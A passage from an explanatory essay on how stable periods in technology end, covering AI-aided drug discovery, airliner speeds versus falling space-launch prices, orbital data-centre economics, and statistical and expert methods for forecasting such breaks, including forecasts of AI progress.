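| 50% and 70% (better targets) | 21 | $238 million |

Raising the Phase I success rate produces 70 percent more approved drugs from the same candidates, but it cuts the cost per approved drug by only 6 percent. Many of the extra drugs that pass Phase I fail in later, more expensive trials. A similar gain in Phase II cuts the cost by 18 percent, because it removes failures before the most expensive trial.

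As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). The first could be zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. The FDA is expected to decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). AI deserves only part of the credit, since the drug's designers relied heavily on physics simulations.

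Zasocitinib has nonetheless done well against deucravacitinib, an older pill that blocks the same protein, TYK2. Stein Gold (2026), in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, reports that 36.5 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9 percent on deucravacitinib. Stein Gold, who led the trial, attributes the difference to how selectively and for how long zasocitinib blocks TYK2.

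Computer-aided design can therefore produce a much better drug for a target that researchers already understand. Rentosertib is a test of the more ambitious claim that AI can find new targets, and results from its final trial are not due until the end of 2029.

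## Jet airliners and space launch since 1960

Airline passengers travel at about the same speed as they did in 1960. The price of launching a kilogram into orbit was also fairly stable from about 1970 to 2010, then fell by a factor of about seven. The two industries share much of their engineering and many of their companies, so comparing them helps explain why one stable period ended and the other continues.

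### Why airliners stopped getting faster

The DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 200 miles an hour. The Boeing 707 of 1958 cruised at nearly three times that speed, about 80 percent of the speed of sound (Mach 0.8). If speeds had kept rising at that rate, airliners would have reached about 1,250 miles an hour by 1976. Concorde entered service that year and cruised at about 1,350, but airlines did not widely adopt supersonic flight, and the newest large airliners cruise at about Mach 0.85.

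Drag is the main reason airliner speeds have barely risen since 1960. Air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so some of it exceeds the speed of sound before the aircraft does. This creates shock waves, and drag rises steeply. Better wing shapes have delayed this effect, but manufacturers have used them mostly to save fuel.

An aircraft needs much more thrust for its weight to fly faster than sound. In level flight, thrust equals weight divided by the ratio of lift to drag. That ratio was about 17 for a Boeing 747 and about 7 for Concorde at Mach 2, so Concorde needed 2.4 times as much thrust per tonne. Its engines were very efficient at that speed, which made up for part of the difference, but it had only about 100 seats. On an Atlantic crossing, it burned roughly a tonne of fuel per seat, several times as much as a 747.

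Noise then limited where Concorde could fly. Sonic booms from military aircraft broke windows in the 1960s, and the United States has banned civil supersonic flight over land since 1973 (Novak, 2026, *FAA Takes First Step to Scrap the Ban on Supersonic Flights*). Oil prices jumped the same year, and most airlines that had planned to buy Concorde backed out. Only British Airways and Air France flew it in regular service, using 14 aircraft, and the last flights were in 2003. The British and French governments never recovered the money they spent developing it.

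Only the speed of airliners was stable in this period, while their fuel efficiency and safety improved. The International Council on Clean Transportation estimated in 2020 that new airliners burned 41 percent less fuel for the same work than those of 1970. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague estimated that the risk of dying on a flight fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. The swept-wing jet became a dominant design, like the rotary cement kiln, and airlines kept refining it for the qualities they paid for.

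### Supersonic projects in 2026

In June 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed lifting the ban on civil supersonic flight. The agency would regulate noise instead, according to Walsh's *FAA Proposes New Rules For Civil Supersonic Flight* (2026). Daleo's *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban* (2026) reports that a presidential order requires final noise standards by mid-2027. NASA has built an experimental aircraft, the X-59, to make a much quieter sonic boom. It had reached Mach 0.95 by early June, according to Tech Times' *NASA X-59 Supersonic Flight Imminent as Congress Moves to Lift 53-Year Ban* (2026).

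The American company Boom is developing a supersonic airliner called Overture. Its smaller test aircraft has flown faster than sound without a sonic boom reaching the ground, because the atmosphere bent the sound upwards. This works only at speeds slightly above Mach 1. Boom first ran the core of its new engine in November 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*). Boom had been aiming for 2029 with Overture, but the head of United Airlines, Scott Kirby, said in October that it would take longer (EconoTimes, 2026, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*).

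New noise rules would open more routes to supersonic aircraft, which would help a manufacturer spread its development costs. But the rules wouldn't reduce drag, so supersonic passengers would probably still pay for much more fuel than subsonic passengers do. Even if Overture succeeds, most people could go on flying at Mach 0.85.

### Launch prices since 1957

Harry Jones (2018), in *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost*, a NASA paper, compares what it cost to put a kilogram into low Earth orbit on dozens of rockets. (He is a third Jones, unrelated to the two economists' work discussed earlier.)

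| Rocket | First launch | Dollars per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Vanguard | 1957 | 894,700 |
| Proton (Soviet) | 1965 | 4,100 |
| Saturn V | 1968 | 5,200 |
| Average of rockets introduced 1970–2000 | | 18,500 |
| Space Shuttle | 1981 | 61,700 |
| Zenit 2 (Soviet) | 1985 | 4,400 |
| Falcon 9 | 2010 | 2,700 |
| Falcon Heavy | 2018 | 1,400 |

*Figures from Harry Jones, in 2018 dollars.*

Launch costs varied widely around the average. No Western rocket introduced between 1970 and 2000 was as cheap per kilogram as the Saturn V, which had carried astronauts to the Moon, so Western launch costs rose at the start of the stable period. Several Soviet and Chinese rockets also cost far less than the average, though government subsidies may explain some of that. SpaceX's Falcon 9 cost a little over a seventh of the average, but only about a third less than the Proton.

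The Falcon 9 figure is also too low for most launches. Harry Jones divided SpaceX's 2018 list price of $62 million by the rocket's maximum payload, which it can lift only if SpaceX discards the booster, the large first stage. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) uses $3,600 per kilogram for launches that recover the booster. The 2010 version of the rocket carried less than half as much as the 2018 version, so the price per kilogram fell over several years.

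### Price and cost

Harry Jones's table mixes launch prices, which customers pay, with launch costs, which the launch provider bears. It gives list prices for SpaceX and total programme spending for the Shuttle.

The difference matters now because SpaceX's prices have stopped falling. A standard Falcon 9 launch costs customers $74 million, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX’s Tuesday twilight Falcon 9 rocket launch sends 29 Starlink satellites*. That is 19 percent more than in 2018, but US consumer prices rose about 30 percent, so the real price has fallen by less than a tenth. Small satellites that share a rocket pay 40 percent more than they did five years earlier, according to Payload's *The Promise Of A World of Low Launch Prices*. Payload attributed an earlier rise partly to inflation and partly to SpaceX's power to charge more when customers faced a two-year wait.

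SpaceX's costs have probably fallen much further. The company doesn't publish its cost per launch, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite estimates that its profit margin is as high as 75 percent. At that margin, a $74 million launch would cost SpaceX $18.5 million. Anyone looking only at prices would see a new stable period since 2018 and could miss a second large fall in cost.

### Why launch became cheaper

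SpaceX was already advertising low prices before it first reused a booster in 2017, although people often credit reusable boosters for the fall in prices. Harry Jones wrote in 2018 that reuse had not yet saved customers money. The Shuttle was also reusable, but it was one of the most expensive launchers in the record because thousands of people had to prepare it for each flight.

Harry Jones thinks the main obstacle was a lack of competition. The US government was the main customer, cared most about reliability, and usually paid contractors their costs plus a fee. A contractor that found a cheaper method would earn little from it. In 2008, NASA instead agreed to pay SpaceX a fixed $1.6 billion for 12 delivery flights to the International Space Station, so the company could keep whatever it saved.

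SpaceX saved money by making most parts itself, using nine identical engines on the Falcon 9 and employing fewer people. NASA later estimated that developing the rocket under a traditional contract would have cost $1.38 billion, compared with about $440 million for SpaceX. These changes required no new physics, and Harry Jones describes much of SpaceX's approach as ordinary practice in other industries.

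Reusing boosters then allowed SpaceX to launch far more often without building a new one each time. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, filed for its June 2026 share sale, reports that one booster had flown 34 times. But cheaper launches did not attract enough outside customers to fill these flights, so SpaceX created its own demand with Starlink, its satellite internet service.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
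| SpaceX launches | 98 | 138 | 170 |
| Tonnes carried to orbit | 1,210 | 1,699 | 2,213 |

*Figures from SpaceX, including Starship tests.*

Charting the Rubicon's *SpaceX S-1 chart pack* shows that SpaceX's own missions rose from 63 to 122 over those years, while its missions for customers stayed between 33 and 45. In the mid-2000s, the world made fewer than 70 orbital launches a year. Companies that make synthetic DNA had no similar in-house source of extra demand when their prices fell.

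### What a forecaster could have known before 2010

The average launch price was flat for decades, with no sign of the coming fall, and attempts to lower it kept failing. *Capitalism in Space* (2017), a report from the American think tank CNAS, recounts that NASA had been trying to replace the Shuttle since the mid-1980s without success.

The individual prices were more informative, because the Saturn V and the Soviet rockets showed that launches could be much cheaper than the Western average. Propellant is also a tiny part of the cost. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that propellant for SpaceX's newest rocket costs about $8 per kilogram of payload, less than 1/2,000 of the average launch price before 2000. Airlines spend roughly a quarter of their budgets on fuel, so an aircraft that burns several times as much can't be cheap to run, however well a company manages it. Someone comparing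 the two industries in 2005 could reasonably have concluded that launch prices had more room to change than airliner speeds.

They couldn't have predicted from that when prices would fall. Launch prices had been far above the cost of propellant for forty years, and the Shuttle's designers had also expected to make spaceflight cheap. The best clues to the timing appeared in 2008, when SpaceX first reached orbit after three failures and NASA signed the fixed-price contract. Even these were uncertain, since another company NASA had chosen to develop a cheap rocket, Rocketplane Kistler, had already failed to raise enough money.

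### Starship

SpaceX intends to lower costs again with Starship by recovering and reusing both stages, whereas it discards the Falcon 9's upper stage on every flight. The current version of Starship first flew in May 2026, as Spaceflight Now's *Musk praises “epic” Super Heavy-Starship launch* (2026) reports. On 28 September, a Starship reached orbit for the first time and released 26 Starlink satellites, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026), though an engine failure cut the mission short.

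The next flight, on 13 November, released 26 more. The launch tower's mechanical arms then caught the returning upper stage, the first such catch from orbit. SpaceX lost the booster, according to PBS News' *SpaceX’s Starship returns from orbit and is captured by launch pad arms* (2026). The company has caught boosters before, but never both stages on the same flight. It expects to carry up to 60 of these satellites at a time, more than twice as many as it has so far.

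Starship's cost per kilogram depends mainly on how often SpaceX can reuse the rocket. The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship* puts the cost of building one at about $90 million. If it carries 100 tonnes, construction adds $900 per kilogram when it flies once, $90 when it flies ten times and $9 when it flies a hundred times. Propellant, repairs and staff cost extra. Ten flights would bring most of the saving if repairs stay cheap, but they did not on the Shuttle. The analyst Tim Farrar, quoted in *Starship’s path to reusability looks murky after SpaceX’s S-1* (2026), thinks launches could cost as much as $1,000 per kilogram without full reuse. SpaceX's goal of cutting the historical average by 99 percent implies about $185 per kilogram.

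Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, who work at Google, estimate when launch prices might fall to $200 per kilogram. They use a learning curve, in which the price falls by a fixed percentage each time the total mass launched doubles. SpaceX's price fell about 20 percent per doubling in its early years. When the Falcon Heavy appeared, the price was about $1,800 per kilogram and the company had launched about 400 tonnes. Reaching $200 from there would take nearly ten doublings, or another 370,000 tonnes. That would require about 1,800 Starship launches carrying 200 tonnes each, which they think is possible by around 2035.

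By March 2026 SpaceX had launched about 7,400 tonnes, a little over four doublings, which on this curve implies a price of about $700 per kilogram. SpaceX doesn't sell launches on any of its rockets at close to that price. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say the curve describes what the underlying economics could support rather than what SpaceX will charge, and SpaceX's costs may have followed the curve. But a data-centre company that has to buy launches from SpaceX will pay what SpaceX charges.

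### What AI has done for spaceflight

AI had little to do with the fall in launch prices. The Falcon 9 was cheap before modern AI existed, and its boosters land using conventional mathematical optimisation.

AI has helped more with operating spacecraft. In December 2025 NASA's Perseverance rover drove about 400 metres on Mars along routes planned by Anthropic's Claude, and NASA engineers estimated such help could halve their planning time. AI can also help satellites fly close together without colliding, and engineers use design software to find lighter shapes for parts. None of these uses has yet produced a documented cut in the cost of reaching orbit. They affect small parts of the process, and rocket companies still have to build engines, test them and find out why they fail.

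AI's larger effect has been financial. SpaceX bought the AI company xAI in February 2026 and now rents computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, compared with the $4.1 billion its launch business earned in 2025. Either side can end the Anthropic contract with 90 days' notice. AI also uses money that could go to rockets. SpaceX's accounts show capital spending of $12.7 billion on AI in 2025 and $3.8 billion on space, and the AI business lost $6.4 billion.

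Boom has found a similar source of demand. It plans to use the core of its supersonic airliner engine in a 42-megawatt turbine that generates electricity for AI data centres. If the turbines sell well, the revenue could help pay for the airliner engine, even without AI contributing to its design.

### Data centres in orbit

Spaceflight could help AI in return by putting computers in orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved SpaceX's plan for up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres. The approval is conditional, and the agency deferred part of the application, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026). Neenan's *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reports that SpaceX must have its first satellite in orbit by November 2033 and the whole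 constellation by November 2040. SpaceX hopes to start in 2028.

The FCC's approval allows SpaceX to try the plan but doesn't show that it will work. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) reports that just over 11,000 SpaceX satellites are now in orbit. If each new satellite weighed 2 tonnes and lasted five years, keeping a million in orbit would take 4,000 Starship launches a year, or about 11 a day, with each launch carrying 100 tonnes. SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reports concerns about collisions, pollution from satellites burning up in the atmosphere, and interference with astronomy.

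The cost of launching this computing power depends on the launch price per kilogram and the satellite's weight per kilowatt. A recent Starlink satellite weighs 575 kilograms and produces an estimated 28 kilowatts, or about 20.5 kilograms per kilowatt. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, has assumed 10 kilograms per kilowatt. At a launch price of $3,600 per kilogram, each kilowatt on the Starlink satellite costs about $74,000 to launch, or $14,800 a year over five years.

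| Launch price per kilogram | Today's Starlink (20.5 kg per kW) | Musk's assumption (10 kg per kW) |
|---|---|---|
| $3,600 (Falcon 9) | $14,800 | $7,200 |
| $1,000 (Starship without full reuse) | $4,100 | $2,000 |
| $200 (possible by the mid-2030s) | $820 | $400 |

*Launch cost per kilowatt per year, calculated from figures in Agüera y Arcas and colleagues.*

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare this with electricity for American data centres, which costs $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt per year. Launch is far too expensive today but would be competitive at $200 per kilogram.

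This comparison leaves out the cost of the satellites. Electricity is also a small part of a data centre's cost. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt centre on the ground costs $35–60 billion to build and uses $0.6 billion of electricity a year. Over five years, electricity would be 5 to 8 percent of the combined cost. An orbital data centre would also have to save on power equipment, cooling and buildings, although its own solar panels and radiators would need replacing about every five years.

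SpaceX also argues that AI companies can't get enough electricity on the ground. US generation grew by less than 3 percent a year between 2023 and 2025. A company facing a long wait for a power connection might pay more to put its computers in orbit, but only if SpaceX could launch them sooner than someone could build a power station.

### Cooling, repairs and communication

Critics object that chips are hard to cool in a vacuum, because no air or water can carry the heat away. A satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. The power radiated is

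P = AσT⁴

where A is the radiating area, T is the temperature in kelvins and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 370 K (97°C), each square metre radiates about 1,060 watts. A 100-kilowatt satellite, which could power roughly one modern rack of AI chips, therefore needs about 94 square metres of radiating surface, or a 47-square-metre panel that radiates from both sides. At a cooler 330 K it needs 58 percent more.

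That is much smaller than the 250 square metres of solar panels the satellite would need, and van Berkel thinks cooling without pumps is plausible. But his calculation leaves out heat absorbed from the Sun and the Earth, and the difficulty of moving heat from small, hot chips to a wide radiator. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues still list cooling among the main unsolved engineering problems. The cooling objection is stronger as an argument about weight and cost than as proof that the idea is impossible.

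Repair is a harder problem. Technicians routinely replace failed chips on the ground, but nobody can do this cheaply in orbit. If 5 percent of the chips failed each year, 77 percent would still work after five years. Operators could launch spares, but these add weight and cost money before anyone uses them. Radiation may be less of a problem. In Google's tests, the most sensitive part of its AI chip withstood nearly three times the expected five-year dose before showing irregularities. Occasional errors are probably acceptable when chips are used to answer users' questions, but how they affect training needs more study.

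Training also requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. Van Berkel finds that 8,000 satellites linked by today's lasers would have roughly 3,000 to 13,000 times less network capacity than 8,000 racks on the ground. He roughly estimates that training a leading model in orbit would cost over a hundred times as much as on the ground. Much faster lasers could narrow the gap, but he thinks it is optimistic to expect training in orbit to be competitive even in ten years.

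Running a finished model in orbit is easier than training one, because a single satellite might handle a user's request alone. In the earlier model of feedback between technologies, the return link from space to AI is therefore still close to zero, and orbital computing would at first do more to expand people's capacity to use AI than to speed up its improvement. That added capacity could also help improve AI, though, because developers run existing models to produce training data for new ones.

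## Methods for judging whether a stable period will end

The low cost of propellant showed that launch prices could fall a long way, but not when they would. Forecasters have tried to judge whether and when a stable period will end by reasoning from physical limits, extending past trends, testing data for breaks, looking for signs of instability and asking experts.

### Physical limits

*This Can't Go On* (Karnofsky 2021) argues that today's economic growth has to end because the galaxy is too small for it. If output grew by 2 percent a year for 8,200 years, it would multiply by 1.02^8200, or about 3 × 10^70. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could get beyond it in that time, since even light would travel only 8,200 light years. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's.

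Better data would hardly change this deadline, because even a thousand times as many atoms in the galaxy would allow only 350 more years of growth. Hanson made the same argument earlier with a faster growth rate. In a passage quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth*, he calculates that a world economy doubling every 15 years would grow by a factor of 10^200 in 10,000 years.

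Some readers objected that creativity could keep improving life without using more material, and Karnofsky answered them in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. Measuring growth in energy use avoids that dispute. The blog Do the Math calculates that if energy use grew by 2.3 percent a year, in about 275 years it would exceed what solar panels covering all the world's land could supply. But output can grow faster than energy use, as it has in many rich countries, so this is a much firmer limit on energy use than on the economy.

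The atoms argument shows that growth must eventually change, but not when or in which direction. Karnofsky considers stagnation, collapse and an explosion in which growth speeds up before it reaches the limits. An economy that doubled every year would reach those limits within about 250 years. If steady growth had to end within the next 8,200 years, and every decade were equally likely, the chance of it ending in the next decade would be about 0.1 percent. Karnofsky's belief that this century could be the most remarkable in history therefore rests mainly on the past acceleration of growth and on what advanced AI might do.

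Limits are more useful for judging a single technology when engineers can measure how close the technology is to its limit, as they could with the drag on airliners. Even then, the limit can move, as it did for the light used to print microchips.

### Henry Adams and Ray Kurzweil

The American historian Henry Adams tried to extrapolate history as a whole. In 1904 he proposed a "law of acceleration", based on the doubling of the world's coal output about every ten years since 1840. At that rate, annual output would have grown from a little under a billion tonnes in 1900 to more than 3 trillion by 2020, but the world now mines about 9 billion.

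Adams later applied his law to human thought. In 1909 he divided history into phases, each lasting the square root of the previous phase's length in years. If a "mechanical" phase ran for 300 years and ended in 1900, the next would last about 17 years and the one after it about 4, so thought would reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase ended in 2000 instead, the date became 2025. He expected progress to look like "a straight line to infinity" by then at the latest. Adams could not tell which end date was right, and the choice changed his forecast by about a century. Fisher and Severini treat him as an overlooked forerunner of those who now predict a technological singularity, a point at which progress becomes too fast to follow.

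Kurzweil, who puts the singularity in the mid-2040s, describes technological progress as a chain of S-curves. This description is better than Adams's square roots, at least for computing. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* models chip progress as several S-shaped phases, and *The real cost of sequencing* also explains decades of exponential progress in chips as overlapping S-curves.

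However, a chain of S-curves stays exponential only if new curves keep arriving on time. Suppose each new technology raises the performance ceiling tenfold, and one arrives every ten years. Performance then grows by an average of 26 percent a year. If the next technology takes twenty years, growth falls to 12 percent, and if it never arrives, growth stops. The past curve shows that earlier technologies arrived but gives no other information about the next one.

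### Cost curves

Economists and physicists have tested narrower extrapolations on large datasets. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared six forecasting formulas on 62 technologies, including beer, transistors and aluminium. For each past date, they fitted each formula to the data up to then and compared its forecasts with what happened.

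The two formulas that did best were a general version of Moore's law and Wright's law, which an aircraft engineer proposed in 1936. Under the first, the cost of a product falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Wright's law was slightly more accurate. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast badly, because its extra flexibility let it fit random noise in that data.

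The two laws are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially. Let cost be C and cumulative production Q, with

C = Ae^(−at) and Q = Be^(gt)

Solving the second equation for t and substituting into the first gives C = A(Q/B)^(−a/g), which is Wright's law. With a = 0.1 and g = 0.2, each doubling of production cuts the cost by 29 percent.

The two laws give different forecasts when production speeds up. If a boom raises g to 0.4, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall by about 18 percent a year, while Moore's law predicts that they will keep falling by about 10 percent. Knowing which law is right would be most useful just as a stable period ends, but data from that period can't show which one is. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law predicts too much progress, the other usually does too, by a similar amount.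 Agreement between their forecasts is therefore only weak evidence that either is right.

### How wrong a trend is likely to be

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how much error to expect when extending a cost trend. They model the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Each year y changes by a constant drift μ, which is negative for an improving technology, plus a random shock n_t with standard deviation σ. The shocks are permanent, so after a bad year cost continues from the new level instead of returning to its old path.

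The forecaster estimates μ as the average yearly change over the past m years and extends it τ years ahead. Two errors add up. The τ future shocks contribute σ²τ to the variance of the forecast. The estimate of μ also has a variance of σ²/m, and because the forecaster multiplies that mistake by τ, it contributes σ²τ²/m. In total,

variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

With σ = 0.2, ten years of data and a forecast ten years ahead, the variance is 0.04 × (10 + 10) = 0.8, so the standard deviation is √0.8, or about 0.89. Since y is a logarithm, an error of one standard deviation would put the actual cost above or below the forecast by a factor of e^0.89, or about 2.4.

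| Years ahead | 10 years of data | 30 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 4.7 | 3.2 |

*Factor by which cost may differ from the forecast, at one standard deviation, with σ = 0.2.*

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula with more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies. Errors grew with time much as the formula predicted, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted size, because a good or bad year tended to carry over into the next. Allowing for this raises the factor from 2.4 to about 3.3.

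They also used the method to forecast the price of solar panels, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013. They expected it to keep falling by about 10 percent a year and gave a 5 percent chance that it would be no lower in 2030. By 2024 panels cost around $0.10 per watt, well under the $0.27 the trend implied but inside the forecast's 95 percent range. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a comparison for six energy technologies in which both experts and statistical models predicted that costs would fall more slowly than they did.

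This method has the best record of any here, but the record leaves out technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies for this reason, including nuclear power. Someone forecasting in advance wouldn't know which ones to drop.

The method can also fail badly at a transition. From 2001 to 2007 the cost of sequencing a human genome fell steadily to $7.1 million. With six years of data and σ at 0.3, a forecaster would have expected a cost of about $1.3 million in 2011, give or take a factor of 2.2. The actual cost was $7,743. Farmer and Lafond accept that such breaks happen but say they are too small and rare to ruin forecasts in general. That is reassuring for planning a portfolio of technologies, but it doesn't help a forecaster judge whether one particular trend is about to break.

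### Tests for structural breaks

A break test compares average growth before and after a given date to see whether chance could explain the difference. It can only work once enough later data exist, which takes a long time for economic growth.

Suppose growth has averaged 2 percent for so long that the average is well established, and then it rises to 3 percent. Yearly growth also varies at random, with a standard deviation of σ percentage points. After n years, the new average has a standard error of σ/√n. By the usual standard, the change counts as real if the measured gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80 percent chance of passing, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors, so with a gap of one point,

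n = (2.8σ)²

| Yearly variation (σ) | Years for a 50% chance of detection | Years for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4 | 8 |
| 1.5 points | 9 | 18 |
| 2 points | 16 | 32 |

*Time needed to tell 3 percent growth from 2 percent, if the date of the change is known.*

Karnofsky puts the usual range of world growth at slightly below zero to about 7 percent a year, which suggests a standard deviation of 1.5 to 2 percentage points. With that much variation, a lasting 50 percent increase in the growth rate could take a generation to confirm. If the forecaster also has to search for the date of the change, confirmation takes roughly twice as long, because some date will always look unusual by chance.

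By this measure, it is far too early to say whether the trend in US productivity growth has changed. Output per hour has grown 0.8 percentage points a year faster since 2019 than in the previous business cycle. Annual growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so it would take about 28 years of data to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap that small, and only seven years have passed. A jump to 10 percent growth would be detectable within a year, but it would also be obvious without a statistical test.

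Waiting for confirmation that a trend has changed can make forecasts less accurate. Early in 2025, some measures showed that AI had been improving faster since 2024, but it was unclear whether this would last. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) recalls that he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a sensible response to a possible break, but progress stayed on the faster trend and many of those forecasts were too low.

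### Early-warning signals

Some systems become visibly unstable before they change. The ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed the evidence for this in *Nature* in 2009. A shallow lake, for example, can stay clear for years while fertiliser washes into it, because water plants keep the mud in place. Beyond a certain point the plants die, the water turns cloudy, and removing some of the fertiliser doesn't bring the plants back.

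The lake is like a ball in a valley. After a push, the ball rolls back to the bottom. As fertiliser builds up, the valley gets shallower and the ball returns more slowly, which scientists call critical slowing down. Near the tipping point, a small push can send the ball into the next valley.

Slower recovery also makes the lake vary more, because new shocks arrive before the effects of old ones have faded. If a fraction φ of each disturbance remains after one time step, and each new shock has variance s², the total variance settles at s²/(1 − φ²).

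| Share of a disturbance left after one step | Steps to lose half of it | Variance (if s² = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 7 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 69 | 50 |

Researchers can look for rising variance, or for successive measurements becoming more alike, without knowing exactly how a lake works.

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes the best test, an experiment on a whole lake. Ecologists gradually added top predators to the lake over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. The warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. Similar signals preceded eight abrupt changes in the Earth's ancient climate, but researchers picked those cases because an abrupt change had followed. The cases therefore don't show how often the same signals appear without an abrupt change following.

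Some sudden transitions may also give no warning, and variance doesn't always rise before a tipping point, according to *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012). The approach works best where the same kind of transition happens repeatedly. Scheffer and colleagues' 2009 review, as quoted in Kloor's *Just Before Collapse* (2009), gives lakes and human physiology as examples of systems whose thresholds researchers may be able to find this way.

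These warning signs are much less suited to technology because they depend on a system returning to balance after a shock. In Farmer and Lafond's model, each shock to costs persists in full, so φ is already 1 in ordinary times and can't rise as a transition approaches. Cost records are also short, often only 15 or 20 yearly figures, which is too few to show a trend in variance.

Many technological transitions don't start with the old technology becoming unstable. Steamships were still getting slightly faster when aircraft took the Atlantic speed record, and Sanger sequencing was still getting cheaper when new machines replaced it. Watching only the ships or the old sequencers would not have shown that a transition was coming.

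The signals might work better for an industry that keeps an old design out of habit. American cement makers, for example, tried the preheater in the 1950s and went back to their old kilns. If an industry made several such attempts and each lasted longer than the one before, its attachment to the old design would be weakening. But few industries make enough failed attempts to show a pattern.

### The record of AI forecasters

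Experts can use information that isn't in any data series, such as what engineers are working on, but their record of forecasting technology is uneven. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined the breakthrough technologies picked by MIT's *Technology Review* and judged the forecasts poor. The paper suggests watching for components that are already improving rapidly, as computer chips were for decades, instead of looking for exciting science.

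In October 2026 Todd scored forecasts of AI against 18 months of progress. The forecasters included AI researchers, company leaders, the public, Todd himself and "superforecasters", who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
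| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP or employment | None by now (most forecasters) | None |

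*Forecasts and outcomes from Todd.*

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had given AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027.

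Todd attributes some of his errors to misreading low test scores. When ability grows steadily, a score often doubles at regular intervals at first, so a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as much progress as one from 10 to 20 percent. He had treated the rise from 2 to 4 percent as equal to one from 10 to 12 percent.

These misses are less independent than they look, because the unexpectedly faster trend after 2024 explains several of them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found, however, that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was almost exactly right, at 40 percent. The same group's forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* reports that a January 2026 forecast of the length of software tasks that AI could complete already looked too low by early March.

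The last row of Todd's table matters most for judging economic growth. Forecasters were badly wrong about AI's abilities but correctly predicted that the economy would barely change, so their bias about AI is no reason to assume the same bias about growth. But the test covered only 18 months, and it was easy to predict that there would be no large economic effect in that time.

Expert forecasts of long-run growth are harder to score. In a 2018 study that drew on a survey of economists, Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus forecast that world output per head would grow 2.1 percent a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Nobody can fully check that forecast this century, and the economists answered before modern AI existed.

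Surveys about AI can also over-represent a particular opinion. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* relied on polls to argue that AI would probably match human intelligence by mid-century. Fisher and Severini point out that only 31 percent of those asked replied, and about two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences run by the pollsters. People who attend such conferences are more likely than others to think human-level AI is coming.

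### Views of history

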